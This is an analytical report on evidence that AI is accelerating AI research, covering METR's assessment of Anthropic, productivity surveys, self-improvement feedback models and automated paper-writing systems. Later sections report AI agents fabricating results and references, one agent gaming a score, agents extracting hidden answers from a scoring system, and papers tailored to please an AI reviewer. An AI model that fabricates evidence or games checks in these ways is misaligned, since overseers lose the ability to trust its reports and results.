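Changes in what staff delegate could hide real improvement. Suppose that in March, 80% of requests are routine and agents complete 40% of them, while they complete 10% of the unusual ones. By October agents complete 80% of routine requests and 30% of unusual ones, but staff have grown bolder and only 40% of requests are routine. Overall success goes from 34% to 50%. Anyone who saw only the totals would think that agents had become about one and a half times as successful, though their success rate had doubled on routine work and tripled on the rest. (All of these numbers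 are invented.)

Staff probably do behave like this to some extent, since OpenAI reports that they now delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes part of the problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The bias could also go the other way if people learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the model. OpenAI could settle this by giving its old and new models the same sample of past requests. Without such a test, Naam's widening gap is a fairly weak reason to doubt that METR's pace applies to real work.

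### How much reliability research needs

For some research, a 50% success rate is enough. If an agent is trying to make a program run faster, a computer can time the result, discard the failures and let the agent try again. If each attempt is independent and has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed tasks succeeds half the time, five attempts raise overall success from 50% to only about 66%, and more attempts can't raise it above two-thirds.

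When nobody can easily check the result, even an 80% success rate may be too low, since the agent may build on its own mistakes. The 80% horizon is therefore a better guide than the 50% horizon to work that an agent would have to do unsupervised. It is also the measure on which AI inside OpenAI has shown the least progress.

### Whether needing help counts as failure

According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Many of these tasks were not done autonomously, since the work would have stopped or changed without the intervention. The November figures exclude them, so the success rates are lower but more relevant to autonomous research.

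Excluding every task with an intervention may be too strict. A person might step in because the agent has misread the data, but she might also answer a question that any new colleague would have asked, or change her mind about what she wants. Only the first case clearly shows that the agent would have failed alone. OpenAI's figure doesn't separate these cases, so agents could probably have finished a somewhat larger share of tasks unaided than they did.

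Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer the AI or contribute to the work. This figure has a similar problem, because a change that a programmer half rewrote counts the same as one where she typed a single sentence of guidance. Code for products that billions of people use may also get more human attention than an experiment would, regardless of what the AI could do alone.

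These distinctions hardly matter for an assistant, which is still useful if it has to ask a researcher one question before doing a day's work. An agent with a standing goal may have nobody to ask, so it would need to recognise when it lacks information and either find a substitute or choose sensibly without it. METR's tasks rarely test this because their instructions already contain what the agent needs.

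## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An assistant that often needs help can still make its users faster, so AI could speed up a company's research years before any agent does research by itself. The forecasts for 2027 depend on this speed-up having already begun and on it compounding.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on headcount, spending on AI agents and the computing power used to train models. They didn't have unrestricted access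 to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR's main figure comes from the AECI. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. When METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

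The answer depends heavily on models that the public can't test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to the Indian Express. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Without them, one could still argue for that view.

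METR also explains how it could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates have recently risen further, and at times the index has grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

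METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe the same year at Anthropic without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so if its guess is right, AI's share has grown since then. It found no sign that AI had yet made highly significant contributions to model training entirely on its own. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic described the findings the same way in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and added that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

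Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was also losing confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

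The redacted material includes most of the key evidence. It often has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

### Compute, money and training methods

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up in the company's progress. Anthropic has presumably kept using more compute each year, and this still improves its models. But if compute grows no faster than before, it can't explain why progress has sped up.

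This fits a later account by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, he wrote that algorithmic progress, which means getting a better model from the same amount of computing power, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

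Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company using the same amount of training compute two years later could train a model as good as one that would previously have needed 36 times as much. If most progress comes from these efficiency gains, speeding up researchers matters a great deal, because researchers find the improvements.

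Kaplan's account doesn't show that AI is responsible, though. Algorithms were already improving quickly when people did nearly all the work. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. A company could use the same amount of training compute and still speed up by running many more experiments.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who attribute much of the gain to spending of this kind. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

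Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research in one year and gains 10 points on an index, then spends $4 billion the next year and gains 20 (the numbers are invented). Progress is twice as fast, but each point now costs $200 million instead of $100 million. If the same pattern holds, doubling the speed again would cost $16 billion a year. Investors might pay for one or two more doublings, but not for many.

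METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of this argument, because research budgets also pay for experiments, data, staff and AI agents. METR had information on several of these, but readers can't work out from the public version how much each contributed. The two explanations can also both be true. If Anthropic doubles its pace by spending more and more on agents, both the agents and the increased spending explain the acceleration.

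New training methods could also produce a jump of this size. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index grew 90% faster over two years than over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. That matches METR's 1.9 times, and it happened when AI could do very little research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast.

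METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the acceleration at Anthropic came later. But the earlier case shows that progress can nearly double in speed without AI doing the research. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* reports that some people read METR's result similarly, as a single jump or as the effect of moving more compute into reinforcement learning. METR's guess of 80% allows for some contribution from such causes, but they would have to account for most of the acceleration to make the case for AI-driven progress weak.

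### Google and OpenAI

Better models don't seem to speed up research automatically. Google DeepMind, another leading company, said in October that its research had not sped up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

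Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, was more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29. He called RSI a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. His claim does not necessarily contradict the October finding, because Google had released newer models since then and "RSI" can cover quite modest help from AI. That finding is better evidence on the pace of progress because it comes from a measured trend, but it may already be out of date.

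OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, but the record of its pretraining loss that it published on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows a dramatic change.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Perplexity expresses the same thing in a different form:

perplexity = e^loss

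A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI called on other companies to publish their figures and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development.

From OpenAI's data, METR calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is striking because loss normally gets harder to reduce. The standard scaling laws have roughly this form:

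loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

Here *C* is training compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and *A* and *α* are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the removable part shrinks by the same proportion every year. The yearly drop in loss should therefore get smaller, but OpenAI's has grown.

Pretraining at OpenAI has clearly improved, but the loss record doesn't show whether AI was responsible. The company's researchers said that people supplied the core ideas for GPT-6 Astra, but AI may still have helped to test them faster. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests it doesn't think this has started yet.

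A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster, because pretraining is only one stage of training and code is only one kind of text. Companies may have put less effort into pretraining while they concentrated on reinforcement learning, which would make the earlier years look slow. The loss record is good evidence that pretraining had not run out of improvements, but weaker evidence that AI is finding them.

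### Why faster staff don't bring equally fast progress

Staff at AI companies report much larger gains than any of these measures of progress show. In February, the median Anthropic researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The average staff estimate then rose to 4 times with Mythos Preview and about 12 times in October. METR considers the October figure very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

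Companies need to know how much AI raises the value of their employees' work, but people often think about how much faster they finish a task. METR tried to measure the two separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents said AI made them 3 times faster at the median, but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

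The gap arises because people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them quick. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard for her data in ten minutes. Doing it herself would have taken two days, so she feels much faster, but she wouldn't have built it without AI because it isn't important to her project.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR experiment in which people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The sample could also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

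Experiments would be better, but they have been hard to run because developers are reluctant to work without AI. In a trial that began in August 2025, a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred other developers, and METR (2026) concluded that the results did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a test for claims about AI's effect on productivity. If AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should be equally happy to give up AI and instead have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay says it is very unlikely that Mythos Preview was that useful.

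Even real gains in staff productivity speed up progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that staff were really about 1.6 times as productive in the spring. Todd reckons this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

A simple way to extend this is to assume that progress rises as a fixed power of productivity:

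speed-up in progress = productivity^*a*

Since 1.6^*a* = 1.2, *a* is about 0.39.

| Gain in staff productivity | Source of the figure | Implied speed-up in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Greenblatt's estimate, spring 2026 | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff in October 2026 | 2.6 times |

The middle row is consistent with Anthropic's own view that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double its pace. It also matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that forecasters derive from METR's assessment. For that assessment to be right, staff would need to be about 4 times as productive in October, a third of what they reported.

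METR's survey can explain part of that difference. Its respondents' gains in speed were 1.5 to 2.1 times their gains in value, and dividing 12 by those ratios gives roughly 6 to 8. Ordinary exaggeration could explain the rest, as could a compute shortage that worsens as staff work faster. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate but far from enough to establish it.

### What would show that the gains compound

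A doubling in pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-time improvement. If Anthropic stays at its present speed, it will make as much progress each year as it used to make in two. If its pace doubles again each year, it will make four years' worth of progress at the old pace next year and eight the year after. The data so far fit both possibilities, because they cover only a year since the change and METR's confidence interval is wide.

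The difference depends on the strength of the feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026), whose co-authors include two METR researchers, models this loop. Better AI raises research output, and more research output improves AI. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its overall strength.

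In the simplest case, call that strength *r*. A 10% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of 10*r*%, then 10*r*²%, and so on. If *r* is below 1, these add up to a limited total:

total improvement = 10% / (1 − *r*)

The original 10% grows to 20% and stops if *r* is 0.5, and grows to 100% if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or above, there is no limit, and AI can keep improving itself without extra help. Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, which in this simple version puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2. The original 10% would then grow to at most 12.5%.

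Wu and co-authors estimate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. METR's later assessment of Anthropic should raise estimates of the loop's strength somewhat. But a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI doesn't by itself mean that *r* has passed 1, since part of it may come from heavier spending on agents. The paper also distinguishes narrow from broad ability. AI could become very good at improving scores on AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work, and the AECI wouldn't show the difference if it consists mostly of tasks like those in the benchmarks.

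The clearest sign of compounding would be a pace of progress that keeps rising over the next several models while spending on compute, data and staff grows no faster than before. A pace that held steady at 1.9 times the old one, even for years, would suggest a one-off gain. Evidence that AI had begun to make important training advances on its own would also matter, because progress would then depend much less on how much time people can spend directing AI.

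In the spring, Todd named some signs to watch for, and the results so far are mixed. He expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% time horizon of about six hours if it represented six months of progress in two months. METR measured about half that. He also asked whether the next big models would stay above the earlier trend, and Anthropic's unreleased models have stayed above it.

Another of his signs is the price of renting AI chips, which outsiders can follow. If AI workers become much more valuable, companies should pay more for the chips that run them. The price normally falls by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Popular products such as Claude Code could also have caused that rise, so only a long rise would be good evidence that AI is speeding up research.

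Companies could get a more direct answer by experiment. METR suggests improving its survey by actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month. A company that did this with a few randomly chosen research teams would learn how much AI contributes to their work, and repeating the test with each new model would show whether that contribution was growing. The teams would lose a month of AI help each time, which is a lot to give up for a company racing its competitors.

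## Systems that take a study from idea to submitted paper

At AI companies, the speed-up comes mainly from AI that assists researchers. Other systems attempt a whole study alone, from the question to a finished paper. People usually still choose the subject and decide where to submit the paper, but the systems can work for days in between without them.

Between 2004 and 2009, a robot scientist called Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genetics, then chose and ran the experiments to test them. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), people gave Adam a logical model of the organism and interpreted its results. Language models have since made the approach far more general, because they can read papers, write code for many kinds of experiment and draft the paper.

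### From an idea to peer review

The best-known of the newer systems is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how it works, and the journal Nature published the study, according to UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*. The system does machine-learning research. A person names a subfield, and the system then works through four phases:

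1. Ideas. A language model proposes hypotheses with plans for testing them. It searches a database of published papers and drops any idea that is too close to existing work.
2. Experiments. The system writes a program and runs it. If the program crashes, the system records the error. If it works, another model inspects the graphs for mistakes. The search then branches, with some attempts repairing failed programs while others improve on successful ones. It starts with a basic working version, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and finally removes parts of the method to see what each contributed. After each of these steps, a model picks the best attempt as the starting point for the next.
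3. Writing. The system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and graphs, and searches the literature again for papers to cite.
4. Review. An automated reviewer writes five separate reviews, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15.

The team sent three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed, so it withdrew this one. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

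The workshop was fairly easy to get into. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and its organizers wanted negative results, which the paper reported. The team's researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

People also chose which papers to send. At each stage they kept the most promising outputs, checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and the formatting was right. They didn't edit the papers, but they screened for incorrect code, which is one of the system's common failures. One success in three therefore overstates how well an unfiltered batch would have done.

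A system that publishes alone would have to do this filtering itself, and the automated reviewer isn't strict enough. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected, was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66%, but on different papers, in a 2021 experiment at another conference where two committees judged the same submissions. The automated reviewer was more likely to accept bad papers than to reject good ones, and accepting bad papers is the more serious mistake for a system that can write hundreds of them. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and rejected 17% of those that the conference had accepted. For the human reviewers, the figures were 17% and 52%.

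### Choosing topics without a person

FARS, a system from the company Analemma, is the closest thing so far to continuous publication. It began its first public run on February 12, 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system ran for 417 hours, or about 17 days, and produced 166 papers on AI, about one every two and a half hours.

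The team gave FARS nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents, and encouraged it to explore beyond them, which it did in 94 of the papers. For each project, one agent reads the literature and drafts a proposal, and others criticise it. If proposals keep failing this check, the system goes ahead with the best one. Further agents plan the experiments, run them and write the paper, even when the results are negative. No one intervened during a project, and the papers went onto a public web page with their code and logs.

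FARS ran by itself as far as posting, in the sense that work would not have stopped if nobody had turned up. It is weaker at the last stage of the loop because its projects run independently of one another, so it can start a new study without a person but does little to build on the previous study. Tang and colleagues list learning from failed attempts among the things that future systems need.

The run cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Volunteer reviewers, nearly all of them experienced, assessed 140 of the papers on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is good enough to accept. The average rating was 3.17, and nobody gave an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviews. The reviewers were asked not to mark papers down for being short, so those at a normal conference might have given lower scores.

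A similar project in economics, Project APE at the University of Zurich, uses Claude Code to generate ideas for policy studies, fetch public data, analyse it and write the papers. Eleven models from seven companies rank the ideas and check the work, so that no model judges its own work (*Project APE*, 2026). Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* counts 651 papers written with no human guidance. The papers compete against human-written ones in a tournament (Zampa, 2026). But the judge is an AI model that may be biased, and the project warns against using the papers to make policy (*Project APE*, 2026).

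Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested how much the starting instructions matter, using a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding agent. People set only a broad area, in one or two sentences. The agent wrote at least 15 candidate questions per run, sent its top five to another model for criticism and chose one. It then did the study on a laptop and wrote it up. A model from a different company reran the analysis and reviewed the write-up, and the agent revised the draft.

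Fujimura reports all five runs rather than a selection. Each produced a complete paper without research advice from a person. The research questions were about society or the environment, such as whether satellite data can show one-year changes in tree cover.

Even so, the instructions strongly influenced the choice of topics. While Fujimura was developing the system, one model kept proposing studies of computer systems. After a new version of the instructions dropped computer science as the field and suggested societal problems, 14 of the model's 15 candidates were about societal problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the suggestion may not explain the whole shift. The final runs were not very varied, since four of the five used the same kind of satellite data.

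### Starting from a problem that people set

ScientistTwo, which a team at Google Cloud presented in September 2026, gets better results with a narrower task. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, gave the system 107 problems from papers already accepted at leading conferences, along with the code, and asked it to beat the method in each paper.

The system lists the method's weaknesses, proposes fixes and ranks them by novelty. It first tries the best ideas on a small part of the data to save compute, and runs the full experiments only for those that work. It uses both successes and failures to come up with the next round of ideas. Once the system has drafted a paper, an AI reviewer criticises the draft, and another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms. A final agent can send the whole project back for a better idea.

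ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. A paper took about two and a half days and cost $3,765.

Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of the system's papers with accepted papers by people and rated the two groups about equal overall, which is the strongest result for any of these systems. But the system was given problems from accepted papers, so there was already evidence that researchers cared about them and a way to measure success. People had therefore done most of the work of choosing a question before the system started.

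The AI reviewers' scores need more caution, because one reviewer, ScholarPeer, both criticised the drafts and graded the finished papers. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the papers, while a separate reviewer whose feedback the system had never received accepted 72.1%. On a subset of 49 papers, a second round of criticism raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 79.6% to 93.9%, while the separate reviewer's fell from 73.5% to 69.4%. The second round seems to have tailored the papers to ScholarPeer without improving them.

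In one text-processing task, the team also gave ScientistTwo its own result as the next problem. The system first improved on the human method by 10.9%, then on its own method by 9.6%, and then on that second method by 8.2%. This is a small version of the full loop, though the system never had to decide whether the problem was still worth working on.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers also work on a problem that people set, but they don't write papers for a journal or conference. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study from April in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. This stands in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the training closes:

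performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) / (best possible strong model − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one could reach 80% with perfect training. If training on the weak model's answers brings the strong model to 70%, the score is 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, compared with roughly 112 for the two people if they worked eight-hour days. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, which makes it easier to find a method that suits one particular test.

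In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that some of the success carried over to other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly.

People chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each agent a different, vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance was harmful, as the agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed order of work than when the agents planned it themselves.

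| System | What people chose | What people did later | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | A subfield or workshop theme | Filtered the outputs, submitted three papers | About $15 per paper |
| FARS | Nine optional starting topics | Checked a few papers and sent them to arXiv | $1,120 per paper |
| Fujimura's system | A broad area | Nothing during the study | About $2 per paper for outside criticism, plus subscriptions |
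| ScientistTwo | The exact problem, data and measures | Rated some of the papers | $3,765 per paper |
| Automated alignment researchers | The problem, the score and rough directions | Threw out results that cheated | $18,000 for the study |

The figure for The AI Scientist comes from *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues that covers the field up to April 2026. The costs don't all cover the same things, so they are only a rough guide.

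### How often the papers are wrong

Kong and colleagues conclude that AI produces papers faster than it can show they are correct. Even leading models made up results, missed hidden errors and judged novelty unreliably. Sometimes the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong method. Fully automatic systems had not consistently reached the standard of major conferences.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on error rates. The researchers gave three ordinary coding agents a field of computer science, such as computer vision, and brief guidance on how to do research. The agents wrote 117 papers for about $9 each. Two of the researchers then checked every paper against its code and results.

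| Agent | Paper doesn't match its code or results | False or incorrect references | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

None of the papers was good enough for a top conference. Codex reported its work most honestly, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper and often described the work as a pilot study. Kimi Code planned 13 and spent the least time running them, so it had more gaps to fill with invented results. Giving Codex much more powerful hardware didn't improve its papers, which suggests the problem was the design of the experiments.

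Readers can't see most of these faults from the paper alone. An automated reviewer from Stanford gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, about the same as the average for human submissions to ICLR 2025. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code, the average fell by 0.85. An agent can write a convincing account of an experiment it never ran, and a reviewer needs the logs to detect this.

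The FARS reviewers did have the logs. They recorded integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). About 7% of reviews mentioned fabricated results and 6% mentioned nonexistent references. These rates are hard to compare with those in the table because the volunteer reviewers may have checked less thoroughly than Zhang and colleagues did.

Poor judgement of novelty is harder to count, but the FARS reviews give some idea of it. Reviewers praised the method's soundness in 64% of reviews and its novelty in only 32%. They criticised the experiments in 93% of reviews, most often for covering too few datasets or for producing results that might not apply elsewhere.

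### Whether newer models still fail this way

Most of the agents in these studies are from early 2026 or before, and AI companies have released much better models since. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), from August, still found 45 kinds of failure across 100 research tasks. It traces them to one general weakness, agents' failure to check what they wrote against what they found or to ask whether their approach was sound.

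Separate checking greatly reduces fabrication. ScientistTwo mostly used Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Without its checking agents, 19 of 1,840 references in a sample of 50 papers were false, 11 papers described a method that didn't match the code, and one project had cheated on its task. The team then added agents to look for these problems, which removed the cheating project and brought the other two counts to zero. Only 1% of the references were false before checking, but they could have affected as many as 19 of the 50 papers, so the 1% rate isn't necessarily a big improvement on the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested.

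Fujimura's runs from October also look better on fabrication. The reviewing model reran the five studies and reproduced the reported numbers every time. The agent's mistakes were in interpreting those numbers. In one study, on wetlands, the agent repeated its analysis with scrambled data, as it had planned. The scrambled data improved the results as much as the real data did, so there was no sign that the real data had helped. The agent had written down in advance how to interpret such a result, but its summary still reported the improvement.

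It corrected this after the review and accepted, at least in part, all 40 criticisms of the five papers. Nobody with access to the data reviewed the final versions. Two other AI models read the finished papers and rated them at or near workshop level, with low marks for novelty. Five papers without human reviewers are weak evidence, but they suggest that newer agents fail more often at interpreting a study than at running it.

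*Spark-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system of the same name that, if repeated experiments don't support a hypothesis, saves the failed attempt as a report and moves on to a new idea. This removes one reason to invent a result, since not every project has to succeed.

Newer models still cheat when they are trying to raise a score. In April's study, one of Anthropic's agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and always chose that answer. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Some agents extracted the hidden answers from the scoring system.

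Claude's methods in the follow-up still worked on tests it hadn't seen. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so this comparison is weak evidence of who is better at research. Claude relied heavily on published ideas. For reducing flattery, 98% of its proposals used the same known technique.

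### Posting a paper and getting it accepted

FARS carried out its studies automatically and posted 166 papers on its own website, but people were involved in submitting papers to arXiv, where researchers share work without formal peer review. Tang and colleagues submitted only a small subset, after people had checked each paper's facts, references and safety and labelled it as AI-generated, without changing its ideas or results.

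Conferences and journals add outside reviewers, and some now welcome AI authors. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-generated research, accepted papers with AI as first author. Its standard seems to have been lower than the main conferences', since the Stanford reviewer gave four of its accepted papers an average of 3.8, compared with 5.5 for a sample from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The Generative Economic Review, a small journal, uses three AI reviewers and a human editor who makes the decision. Its first paper, *Generative Knowledge* (2026), was a mission statement signed by the journal's research agent.

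AI companies and researchers disagree on who should be named as the author of work done by AI. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. These choices affect forecasts of autonomous publishing, because a venue that requires a human author to answer for the work keeps a person involved however good the AI becomes. Yamada and colleagues withdrew their successful paper partly because they didn't want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for disclosing and judging AI-generated work.

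Reviewers' time may be a tighter limit than the rules. FARS wrote its papers in 17 days. Analemma then picked 88 reviewers from 583 applicants, and 55 of them delivered 282 reviews in about three weeks, leaving 26 papers without a review. Three-quarters of the reviews involved some help from a language model, mostly to polish or summarise. If FARS kept writing at the same pace, it would produce about 3,500 papers a year, which would need more than 10,000 reviews at three per paper. Writing that many papers would cost almost $4 million with FARS, but only about $31,000 at the $9 per paper that Zhang and colleagues paid.

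Submitting many papers also makes a first acceptance easy to get. If each FARS paper independently had a 2% chance of acceptance, in line with the two in 95 that averaged 6, a batch of 166 would have about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. One accepted paper is therefore weak evidence of good research unless the system's developers also say how many papers they submitted and who selected them.

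The date when AI starts publishing its own research depends on what counts as publication. If posting is enough, AI began to publish continuously in February 2026, when FARS started posting papers on topics that nobody had assigned. If publication means regular acceptance at a leading conference, with no person choosing the problem or filtering the papers, none of these systems has done it. ScientistTwo's ratings suggest that AI papers could be close to the quality needed for acceptance when people supply the problem. When AI meets the stricter definition then depends on how soon it can find equally good problems by itself, and on whether conferences will accept papers that no person takes responsibility for.

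## Who chooses the questions and judges the results

Even a study that an AI system runs perfectly is wasted effort if the question wasn't worth asking. Optimists and sceptics about timing both tend to expect choosing questions to be one of the last parts of research that AI takes over. People still choose most of the questions, even for the mathematical proofs that are the best evidence of AI's originality.

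### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In September 2026 OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produce for researchers into Epoch AI's six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Epoch AI had divided those phases into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how much of it AI automates.

In January, most of the agents' output was code for experiments and research infrastructure. By August they were producing more in every category, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

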